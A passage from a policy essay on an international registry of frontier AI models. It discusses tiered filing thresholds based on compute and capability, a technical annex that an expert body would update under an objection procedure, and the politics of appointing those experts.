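The short and full entries suggested earlier could become separate tiers. For instance, developers could file only the one-page entry for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full entry, with test results, for a model within 12 months of the best model on an agreed index. If either condition were enough, developers of capable models below 10²⁵ FLOP would have to file too. Governments could add a top tier for models that reach the capability thresholds in the September call, and meet when a model reached that tier.

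Having more than one category gives governments more numbers to negotiate, so talks could fail in more places, but it also gives them more room to compromise. The United States might accept the one-page entry but refuse to share test results, and the registry could still count American models. With a single category, the same disagreement could keep those models out.

The tiers could also change at different speeds. The 12-month tier would change whenever an older model raised its threshold, without a decision by any government. The compute threshold for the one-page entry could stay the same for several years, because its only purpose is to identify models that might matter. Officials would need to keep governments from gradually attaching heavy duties to the lowest tier.

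#### A technical annex

Governments could agree on a short definition and leave the details to an annex. The main text might say that the registry covers the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The annex would say how to count compute, which index to use, how close to the best a model must be to qualify, and when a new version needs its own entry. An expert body would review the annex every year.

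The definition can be updated faster if changes take effect unless governments object. Suppose the experts publish a change in January, governments have 90 days to object, and developers then get three months to prepare. If governments don't object, the new rule would apply from July. If every government had to approve the change, it could take years, and the expert body would in effect only be giving advice.

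The rule for objections also determines who could block a change. If one objection were enough, the United States, China or any other participant could block every update to the annex. The chemical weapons procedure, in which an objection leads to a vote, seems better for a registry, although a government that lost the vote could still leave. Governments would probably be more willing to accept this procedure if the experts' powers were limited. For example, the experts might be allowed to set the compute threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but not to change the duties that national laws attached to it.

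Choosing the experts would then become political. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel, Ukraine abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee. The United Kingdom asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. An annex committee would need such procedures even more, because its decisions would determine which companies had to file. Its members shouldn't work for or hold shares in those companies, but this could make recruiting them difficult, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers.

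The annex can be combined with any of the other designs. A common core with its numbers in an annex seems the most practical combination, because governments would negotiate the politically difficult part once and could correct a faulty benchmark within months. A fixed number could also go in an annex, where the experts could change it without reopening the agreement.
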